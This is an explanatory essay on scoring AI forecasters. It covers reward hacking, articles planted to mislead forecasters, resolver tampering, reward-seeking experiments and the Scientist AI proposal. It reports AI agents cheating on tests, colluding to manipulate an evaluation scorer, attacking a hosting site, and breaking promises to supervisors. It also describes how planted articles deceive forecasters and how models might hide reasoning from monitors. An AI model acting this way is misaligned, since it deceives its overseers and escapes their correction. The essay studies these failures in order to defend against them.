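Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward, which none of the training tasks had involved. A model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. According to Uuk and colleagues, further training against the earlier exploits did not eliminate the behaviour.

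More recent tests have found much higher rates, though for less drastic conduct. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that some models cheated often and that simple instructions barely helped. In results that Rogero reproduces, the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks.

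In other cases, models found the answers. The programming software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Opus 4.6 to recover the answers to a web-search test, two of which succeeded. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, but reports that their methods have become more sophisticated.

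The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Many of the messages between agents were about getting the scorer to accept solutions to seemingly impossible challenges. OpenAI supplied the material and about $400,000 in computing credits, but the researchers said it did not pay them for the report.

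The incident is relevant to forecasting because the agents apparently responded to the grading procedure as well as the task. It also shows that training can reinforce interference before anybody notices. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for more than two months during training, and that OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. The company fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the agents had found a new way to use the same system.

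Uuk and colleagues are more cautious about the evidence as a whole. They rate reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a label for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The rating rests on two studies, Denison's and a 2025 test of reasoning models, both in artificial settings. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it does not include the incidents of 2026. Rogero's evidence is more recent, but much of it comes from AI companies' reports about their own models, and the methods differ too much to combine the rates. Together, the two reviews support the claim that current agents sometimes interfere with scoring, but they do not provide a rate for forecasters.

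None of the cases in Rogero's review involves an AI forecaster altering a question's resolution. Much of the cheating in those cases relied on an answer or a test that already existed. The answer to a live forecasting question does not exist yet, so a forecaster cannot retrieve it. This makes cheating harder, since the forecaster would have to interfere with the event, the evidence, the resolver or the score record.

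### News planted by outsiders

Outsiders can also corrupt an honest forecaster's predictions. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added invented articles to a collection of 17.4 million news stories and tested forecasters on 500 questions from ForecastBench. One invented article per question moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% mark in the intended direction. With five articles pushing each forecast away from its original side of 50%, the main forecaster's average Brier score fell from −0.18 to −0.37. In one case, the forecast probability that a large cryptocurrency company would become insolvent rose from 15% to 95%, though the company did not become insolvent.

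Some forecasts would have crossed the threshold even without planted news. About 12% did so when Lu and Zhang reran a forecaster, and balanced articles on the same topics pushed still more across. The forecasters also used small models, and stronger ones may be harder to fool. The small models forecast poorly even without planted news. Always reporting the overall frequency of "yes" answers would have scored −0.127, better than the main forecaster's −0.18.

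When Lu and Zhang's attackers mislead a forecaster with false articles, the forecaster still does best by reporting its belief, and it loses points when the belief is wrong. The proper scoring rule therefore does not fail in the same way as when a forecaster tampers with resolution. But the same articles could also mislead an AI resolver that searches the web, so a forecaster that could publish articles might gain by using the attackers' method itself.

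### Remedies

Removing the forecaster's power to act prevents more kinds of tampering than any other single measure. Developers can have a separate program collect and save evidence, then give a copy to a forecaster that has no connection to the outside world. The forecaster then cannot run a new search after reading a surprising document, which will make some forecasts worse. People who read its forecasts can still change the outcome, so developers also need to seal the forecasts or use one of the methods for performative predictions. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

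An independent resolver should run on a different model from the forecaster and should not see the forecast. People can then check some of the resolver's decisions. In Bosse and colleagues' benchmark, a careful human resolution took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours and checking 100 would take about 22 hours. If a forecaster had tampered with 15 of the questions, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be about 7%. The people checking also need evidence other than what the resolver used, since a falsified document could fool them too.

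A forecaster can still gain from tampering even if developers correct every false resolution that such checks find. Suppose it gives an event a probability of 0.5 and can falsify the evidence to show that the event happened, but checks catch half of such attempts and restore the true result. If it tampers, the question will resolve as "yes" with a probability of 0.75. Its expected Brier score is −0.1875 if it tampers and reports 0.75, compared with −0.25 if it leaves the evidence alone and reports 0.5. To make tampering lower the expected score, the developers would have to subtract more than 0.125 points each time they caught it.

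Unusually good scores are a poor guide to which forecasts to check for tampering. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR's researchers first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. When they read every run on three groups of tasks, they found many more attempts at cheating, because many had failed and so had not produced high scores. The first method did not work at all on tasks with a maximum score, so they had another model look for suspicious conduct. Brier scores also have a maximum, and an honest forecaster that is confident and right will often come close to it. Developers can monitor the model's written reasoning, but Rogero warns that penalising suspicious reasoning in training can teach a model to hide that reasoning and continue cheating.

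Using several sources helps only if they are independent. If three sources are each wrong 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, a majority of them will be wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three repeat the same report, the majority will still be wrong 5% of the time. Lu and Zhang found that a list of approved publishers stopped planted articles until the attacker put an approved publisher's name on them. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median worked well against one planted article but only roughly halved the effect of five, because the planted articles could then outnumber the real ones. Lu and Zhang recommend using sources with separate and verifiable origins, which would be just as useful to a resolver.

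After the forecaster has answered, developers can also choose at random which questions to score, as with the counterfactual oracle. They should keep the choice secret until the questions resolve, or an agent could tamper with only the chosen ones. Scoring one question in 100 cuts the expected gain from tampering to a hundredth, but it weakens the incentive for honest research just as much. Multiplying the scores to compensate would restore both.

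The random choice still makes tampering riskier. To be sure of affecting the one question that counts, a forecaster would have to tamper with all 100. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of detection, the developers would have about an 87% chance of catching at least one.

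## Language models trained on scores: being scored and trying to be accurate

Independent resolvers and random checks reduce what a forecaster can gain by tampering, but they do not show whether it is trying to be accurate. This is hard to find out for large language models because a good score is compatible with several aims. Developers train these models on scores in two stages. Pretraining scores the probabilities a model gives to the next piece of text. Later, reinforcement learning can score the probability a model states for its own answer or for a future event.

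### The log score applied to text

In pretraining, a model goes through an enormous collection of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It receives the log score for the token that came next, so it scores best when its probabilities match how often each token follows in the text.

Those frequencies can differ from the truth. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" in 70% of the documents that contain it and with "Sydney" in the other 30%. A model then gets a better expected log score by giving Canberra a probability of 0.7 (−0.611) than by giving it 0.99 (−1.389). The model is predicting what the text contains, so the forecast is always resolved correctly, even when the sentence is false. Learning the right capital can still improve the model's score, because encyclopaedias are right more often than careless posts, but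 the model also needs to know which writers tend to get it wrong.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this property deliberately. They trained models to predict invented documents, including accounts of a fictional EU law on programming style. They used about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens for each set of claims. In early trials the models reliably repeated the false claims when asked directly, but often failed to use them in later tasks until the researchers changed the training recipe.

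### A Brier term for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also has the model state its confidence, and subtracts the Brier score for that confidence from the reward. With confidence *q*, the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

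It might seem that a model could do well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Under the Brier score alone, that would be perfect. But if an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, the combined reward averages p². This always rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer. (A bonus of 1 for success had the same effect on the forecaster of a product launch.)

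If the log score replaces the Brier score, the average becomes *p* − H(*p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one in that range. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. Under the log version, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Under the Brier version, it kept trying and was right 34.4% of the time.

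Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that uncertainty would often be justified. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other tests. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Brier score | Calibration error |
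|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | −0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | −0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | −0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | −0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | −0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | −0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | −0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correctness and log | 59.5% | −0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | −0.22 | 0.21 |

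The fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that is right 63% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has an error of exactly 0.37, and correctness-only training did nothing to discourage this. The second model is a fairer comparison, and the Brier reward barely beats it on HotpotQA. The advantage is clearer on the other tests, although an error of 0.21 is still large. On those tests, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 1. The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues think that whether it collapses depends on the data and the size of the model.

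*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

### Training on events that have resolved

The same reward works for forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The model received each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, stated a probability, and was rewarded according to its Brier score. It saw each question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcome. The researchers first used 10,000 real questions and later added 100,000 software-generated ones. They tested the trained models on 1,265 later questions.

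| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | −0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | −0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | −0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | −0.151 | 0.043 |

A version trained on only the real questions, without combining forecasts, scored −0.199, so most of the lead over o1 came from the later changes. The market scored far better than every model. However, simulated bets against its prices made a profit of $52 on $433, almost entirely on questions where the price was near 50%. This suggests that the forecasts contained some information the price lacked.

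The usual training method made the model wildly overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90% and many at exactly 0 or 1. This method, called GRPO, samples several answers to one question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that the division can change which probability the training rewards. With large groups, the training treats each outcome's probability as if it were proportional to

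q(k) / σ(k)

where q(k) is the probability that the evidence supports for outcome *k*, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores the model's various reports would get if *k* happened.

Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 and the model's reports cluster closely around 0.7. A small difference between reports changes the Brier score only 3/7 as much if the event happens as it does if the event doesn't happen. Dividing the scores by these amounts turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, so training pushes the reports towards 0.84. As the reports rise, the distortion grows and the target moves closer to 1. Meteorologists' skill scores are improper for the same reason, since they also divide a proper score by something that depends on the outcome.

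When Turtel and colleagues dropped the division, extreme forecasts fell to 7.9% of the total. But the model then sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so they added penalties for that. With the penalties and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme.

Newer systems also learn to find their own evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search dated news articles and forecast the same event on several dates. Its Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, improved from −0.731 to −0.626 on one benchmark and from −0.612 to −0.528 on another. Ye and colleagues split the expected loss into an information gap, which comes from evidence the model failed to find, and a reporting gap, which comes from misjudging the evidence it did find. They swapped evidence between the trained and untrained models and found that training had improved both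 how well the model found evidence and how well it judged it. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a similar search agent, trained without access to market prices so that it could not copy them.

The choice of proper rule matters somewhat in practice. For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained copies of the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b with five rules and tested them on 965 questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best average Brier score, −0.1648, followed closely by the copy trained on the log score, at −0.1653. The log-trained copy had the better log score, −0.513 against −0.519, and a lower calibration error. Training with a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 0.5 gave the worst Brier score of the trained copies, −0.1731, which was still better than the untrained model's −0.1861. The main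 comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences could be due to chance.

These experiments differ in what determines the reward. In the five-rule comparison, a separate program resolved past questions from later news without seeing the forecasts, so the model could influence its score only through its forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains an agent on live questions and applies the Brier score once they resolve. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) has another language model grade each stretch of the agent's reasoning against a rubric. A forecaster could raise that grade by tailoring its reasoning to the grading model, even if its forecasts didn't improve.

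### Three forecasters with equal scores

A truthful forecaster and a score-seeking one give identical answers to past questions, because honest reporting earns the best score there. A third kind, which predicts what the resolver will record without trying to improve its score, scores equally well. If every training question resolved correctly and no forecast could affect its outcome, all three would report 0.7 whenever the evidence supported 0.7.

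They differ on the mayor's disputed election. Suppose she has a 0.7 chance of winning in court in August, but the resolver plans to close the question in May, so there is only a 0.05 chance that the resolver will record a win.

| Situation | Truthful forecaster | Score-seeker | Resolver-predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past election, correctly recorded | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The resolver closes the question too early | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
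| Nobody will ever score the answer | 0.70 | Anything | What a resolver would probably say |
| A bribe would make the resolver record a win | 0.70, without a bribe | 1, after paying the bribe | 0.05, without a bribe |

In the second row, the truthful forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.47, while the other two forecasters' scores are about −0.05. Errors like this in the training data therefore favour the wrong forecasters. If a resolver instead makes random errors on 10% of questions, a truthful forecaster still loses up to 0.01 points per question, and training will slowly push it towards predicting what the resolver will record rather than what is true. Damani and colleagues avoided much of this error when they trained a model on mathematics by keeping only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. They had found that checking errors could make training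 unstable.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe another case that would separate these aims. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening if the forecaster reports 80%, and a 30% chance if it reports 30%. A score-seeker prefers to report 80%, because the expected Brier score is −0.16 for that report and −0.21 for the other. A truthful forecaster has no preference. A score-seeker that still cares about its score after answering has a reason to keep trying to make its forecast come true.

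Score-seeking can mean several things. A forecaster whose goal is to maximize total accuracy over its lifetime benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, but if the goal is to minimize total inaccuracy, it benefits when people stop asking it questions.

Rubi and Johannes think there is some reason to expect training to produce the truthful forecaster rather than a score-seeker. Both have to estimate the probability, but a score-seeker also has to work out which report would score best. The truthful policy is simpler because it gives the same reports on the training questions without that extra step.

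This argument is more convincing for a system trained only to forecast than for a general-purpose model, which developers train on many kinds of tasks, each with its own grader. A single tendency to do whatever the grader rewards could work for all of these tasks, and learning it might be simpler than learning a separate aim for each. Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to encourage this tendency for much the same reason.

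### Reporting what the model knows

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, centres on the difference between truthful reporting and predicting a human's conclusion. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out but may not put into its answers. In a standard illustration, which Arun retells in a 2026 forum post, a thief steals a diamond from a vault and places a picture of the intact vault in front of the camera. A model that has followed the theft can report that the diamond is gone, and it can also predict that a person looking at the footage will conclude it is safe.

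If people train the model on their own conclusions, both ways of answering score equally well as long as nobody fools the camera. If a thief fools it, people wrongly conclude that the diamond is safe, and training rewards the model for saying so. Switching from the Brier score to the log score would not help, because both reward an honest forecast of whatever the resolver records.

Opening the vault after some answers would expose the difference in those cases. But people most want an oracle's help with questions they cannot check, such as whether a complicated plan contains a hidden danger. A model could have the relevant knowledge and still give them only what they would have concluded themselves.

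### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, a dependence they call reward-seeking. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals it, as when a user asked for an odd number and a version of OpenAI's o3 gave an even one because it had seen a note that the grader rewarded even numbers. But that example was hand-picked, and a model can respond to a grader without mentioning it. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt does not measure reward-seeking well either, because models may recognise the test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

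The researchers changed the models' beliefs with invented documents, using these steps:

1. They took two copies of the same model. One learned from the documents that the grader prefers one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other learned the reverse.
2. Both copies did the same programming tasks.
3. The researchers compared how often the copies used each style. If both tended to follow the grader, the model counted as reward-seeking.

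The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. Following that preference could then have been an attempt to please the user. The preferences were about styles with no correct choice, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers also made versions in which the user or a fictional EU law replaced the leadership.

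To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

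They then tested four versions of o3 without safety training, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of tasks, the versions' tendency to follow the grader rose as training continued, while their preferences between the other parties changed little. The rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

In another test, each model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but finishing the job turned out to require it.

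| Model | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 version | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 version | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it had learned from any documents, so it changed mainly by becoming honest once it believed the grader wanted honesty. A test of falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

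Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also followed the grader more than the original models did. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two such models. Averaged over the three rival parties, the gap in coding style between the two copies was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

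The rise over training comes from a single run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model could mean that the documents had failed to plant the beliefs. They also expect that more capable models might notice the planted beliefs.

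The same method might work on forecasters. Researchers could teach one copy that the resolver will close the mayor's question in May and another that it will wait for the court. If the forecaster is truthful, both copies should give the same probability that she will win. A score-seeker and a resolver-predictor would both change their answers, so the test could not distinguish between them. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to give the forecaster a safe, simulated opportunity to influence the resolver.

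### Scoring a distant forecast through nearer ones

Arun's proposal, which he credits mostly to a colleague named Alex, tries to get good forecasts from a model that seeks a high score, on questions that resolve too late for their outcomes to affect training. He imagines a model called Requiem whose rewards in training always arrived within about a month. For questions that took longer to resolve, a reward model judged how good its answers looked. Requiem's short-term forecasts are excellent, but in August it gives a polished forecast of the November election that turns out to be poor.

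Recursive forecasting replaces one long-range forecast with a chain of short-range ones. For a November election, in August the model forecasts what it will report in September, in September it forecasts what it will report in October, and in October it forecasts the election result. Each forecast is scored a month later, the first two against the model's next report and the last against the result.

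Suppose the reports are 0.60 in August, 0.65 in September and 0.80 in October, and the candidate wins. If the builders penalize each report by its squared gap from the next report, and the October report by its squared gap from the outcome, the scores are −0.0025, −0.0225 and −0.04. Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average value it expects for the number its report will be compared with. In October, that average is the forecaster's probability of a win. In September, it is the average October report the forecaster expects, which equals its own probability of a win if the October forecaster is honest. The same reasoning applies in August, so the August report is an honest three-month forecast.

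This depends on the model caring only about its score over the next month. Suppose the September report was 0.50, and by October the model is sure the candidate will win. An honest report of 1 scores 0 for October but gives September −0.25. If the October model also cares about September's score, it does better to report 0.75, which gives each month −0.0625. Arun says a model might collude with its later versions but is unsure how serious the problem would be. The chain is unnecessary for a truthful forecaster, and it would not make a model accurate if the model mainly wants to please its readers.

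The model must also believe that the builders will carry out the later scoring. Small biases can build up. If every forecaster in the chain is known to add two percentage points out of optimism, the August report will be six points too high. Training can correct this, because each month's error is visible a month later. The method resembles temporal-difference learning, an established reinforcement learning method that trains earlier estimates on later ones. But Arun mainly hopes that explaining the incentives to an already capable forecaster would be enough.

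None of this protects the final resolution. If the model predicts that other AI systems will control the rewards by November, it has an incentive to forecast whatever those systems would reward. Arun therefore recommends the method for questions that will resolve well before any such loss of control. Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If several AI companies ask whether their rivals will stay cautious and the model forecasts that they won't, the companies may all speed up, which would make the forecast accurate.

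### When the aim might not matter

People who use an oracle want accurate answers, and many have no reason to care how the oracle produces them. If a score-seeker is accurate on every question that matters, its pursuit of the score does not harm its users. Recursive forecasting even relies on the oracle seeking its score. Højmark and colleagues accept that reward-seeking would be harmless if it also led to the intended behaviour outside training.

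Random checks strengthen this view, because a score-seeker that cannot tell which answers people will check has a reason to be accurate on all of them. Developers can also tell the model openly that the score is its aim, and a model that then pursues the score is doing what its users asked. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a 2025 paper on training forecasters, includes a test prompt that explains a version of the Brier score and ends with "YOU HAVE TO MAXIMIZE YOUR SCORE."

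I find the argument convincing for tomorrow's rain. Every forecast gets a score within a day, the forecast does not affect the weather, and a town can use several rain gauges that the forecaster cannot reach. The argument is much weaker for a question such as whether a store of nuclear waste will leak within 500 years. Nobody will be able to score the answer in time to use the result, and all three forecasters are equally likely to have a good record on rain. People would have to rely on the model's aim, or on a training method such as Scientist AI that tries to keep score-seeking from developing.

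## Scientist AI: training a predictor without feedback from its effects

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system built around a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is developing it. The designers want a training method that never rewards the predictor for what its forecasts cause. They compare the predictor to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where a planet will go but include no goal for where it should go. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor formally and argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

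### From a news report to a probability

A language model trained on ordinary text learns what people write, including their mistakes. Scientist AI is designed to avoid this by labelling the data before training. A record counts as a factual observation if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Anything else is labelled a communication act, which records who said something, where and when.

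Suppose a local newspaper, the Herald, reports on 3 March that the town's dam is leaking.

1. The labelling software stores "The Herald wrote on 3 March: 'The dam is leaking.'" This record is true even if the dam is sound.
2. A trained model called the Explainer proposes statements that could account for the record. It must include "The dam is leaking", and it might add "The reporter misread an inspection report". These are latent variables, meaning that the data do not show directly whether they are true.
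3. The predictor gives them probabilities. Suppose it starts with a 5% chance of a leak, and expects the Herald to run this story with probability 0.6 if there is a leak and 0.02 if there isn't. Given the story, the probability of a leak is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.019), or about 61%.
4. A user who asks whether the dam is leaking gets the answer 61%. A user who asks whether the Herald will repeat the story tomorrow may get a much higher number.

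A second, independent report of the same reliability would raise the probability of a leak to 98%, but a hundred websites copying the Herald should barely change it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on labelled records should mostly learn about the people who make the claim.

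Forcing the predictor to consider whether each claim is true gives it practice at judging facts. It would otherwise get little, because most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims.

### How the training objective relates to a proper score

The 61% is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior (a starting set of probabilities) and the data. Bengio and colleagues write P_n for the posterior after *n* records and Q for the predictor. They require a training penalty J(Q) that is zero if Q gives the posterior probability for every question and positive otherwise.

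Developers can get such a penalty from a strictly proper score by subtracting the part of the expected score that depends only on how uncertain the outcome is. The remainder is the squared difference between the report and the posterior for the Brier score, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them for the log score. If the posterior probability of a leak is 0.61, a predictor that reports 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.084 with the Brier score and 0.294 with the log score. A predictor that reports 0.61 gets no penalty, even if the dam turns out to be sound.

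When forecasts affect outcomes, the uncertainty part of the score rewards a forecaster for making events easier to predict. J leaves that part out, so an honest forecast gets a perfect score of zero whether the event is nearly certain or a coin toss.

However, nobody can calculate the exact posterior for every statement, so developers cannot calculate J directly. They need a computable substitute, and Bengio and colleagues specify what it has to achieve but don't give a finished formula. Scoring the predictor on recorded observations would not directly test its probability for a leak that nobody ever inspects.

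### What consequence invariance forbids

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions. This applies to the training penalty, how training adjusts the predictor, and the choice between saved versions. Consequence invariance rules out reinforcement learning that rewards real-world results or users' approval. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) adds that training must not reward expected future accuracy either. Otherwise, the predictor could increase its reward by making biased forecasts that persuade engineers to give it more computing power.

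Developers must also compare versions on stored data, not by their error after deployment. In the bank example, a version that announces that a run is certain scores better after deployment than one that publishes an honest 10% forecast. Developers who kept the better-scoring version would keep the one that ruins banks, even if they had trained both safely. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with selection between learners support this rule.

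The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Developers can ask it whether publishing a forecast would start a bank run, as long as they grade the answer against the posterior rather than by whether they like the result.

The formal definition uses rearrangements of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. It requires training to treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. In one example from the paper, a marker moves left or right along a line, and publishing a higher probability of a step to the right makes that step more likely. Left and right are otherwise interchangeable. A predictor with this symmetry that gives "right" a probability of 0.7 at position 2 must give it 0.3 at position −2. It therefore cannot steer the marker to position 5 from both places, but it could steer it to 0, because swapping left and right does not move 0.

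Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry. They admit that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a training process has the symmetry. They also leave open exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain rule about training signals.

### Who chooses between fixed points

The design treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, an action that sets the number from outside. The predictor answers questions such as "What is the probability of a run if we publish 10%?" for many numbers. A stranger's forecast of 90% might be evidence that the bank is weak, but the developers' own decision to publish 90% is not evidence about the bank's earlier condition. Each question has one correct answer, even if several forecasts would be self-fulfilling.

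The scaffold, the software around the predictor, selects what to publish and must follow written criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, a scaffold that selects the fixed point with the least predicted harm would publish 10%.

If there is no fixed point, the scaffold may publish the number closest to the probability that results from publishing it. In the Covid example, publishing 50% leads to no intervention and an 80% chance of many infections, a gap of 30 percentage points. Publishing 51% triggers the intervention and leads to a 25% chance, a gap of 26 points. The scaffold would therefore publish about 51%, even though that number is wrong by its own calculation.

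*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* argues that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose between fixed points. It proposes reporting a range determined by a rule that people fix in advance. Suppose a bank run has a 40% chance if the oracle publishes nothing, but publishing 40% and repeatedly updating the forecast would lead to 10%. A simple version of the rule would have the oracle report "10% to 40%". The paper offers this as an addition to Scientist AI, but notes that the scaffold would have to publish a range instead of a single number.

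Every method of choosing which forecast to publish depends on good answers about the unpublished ones, but only the published forecast has an outcome to check. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurately evaluating such cases an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### The safety bound

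The posterior may be a harmless target, but training could still produce a dangerous predictor before reaching it. To define "dangerous", the designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human control. If H has probability *h*, its log-odds are ln(h/(1 − h)). The scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail, withholding any forecast that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise these log-odds by a set amount α or more. A predictor is dangerous if, according to the posterior, deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds by more than a limit A_safe, compared with publishing nothing.

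The theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors refer to bands of predictors with similar values of the penalty J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts with random settings. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase a band's dangerous share. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is also a billion, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies.

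In each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than C_bad × R_shell. The average over all bands therefore has the same limit. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if a finite C_bad exists | Proved |
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
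| R_shell is tiny | Argued, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors |
| C_bad is small | Argued, because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors |
| The posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, or checked for each use |

The last assumption can fail even if each release looks safe. Suppose α is 0.5 and each of 100 forecasts raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, so all of them pass. If their effects add up, the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 60%.

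To show why R_shell should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm might require 100 mistaken safety judgements for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. Real mistakes would probably be correlated, because a single network makes all the judgements. If one predictor in a million had a blind spot that caused all 10,000 mistakes, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million. In the appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors barely affect J.

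Very poor predictors are another problem for the bound. A predictor that gives every question the same answer forecasts no extra harm from releasing anything, so the guardrail withholds nothing. If the same rule were screening a harmful chatbot, every message would get through even though the predictor made no coordinated errors. Developers would be unlikely to deploy such a predictor, but R_shell depends on the worst band, and a band full of these predictors would push R_shell close to 1. The appendix also gives a version of the bound that weights each band by how likely training is to reach it, which should reduce this problem.

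Bengio and colleagues propose testing R_shell by searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but a random sample of 1,000 predictors with no dangerous ones would show only that the dangerous share is probably below 0.3%. Bengio and colleagues present no experiments of their own, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that empirical tests of each component are under way.

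A weaker result holds even if C_bad is not small. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the posterior, so deploying it becomes safe if deploying the posterior would be. This does not guarantee that the predictor is safe at any particular stage of training. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the whole argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The argument does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

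### Questions, computing, precision, tampering and aim

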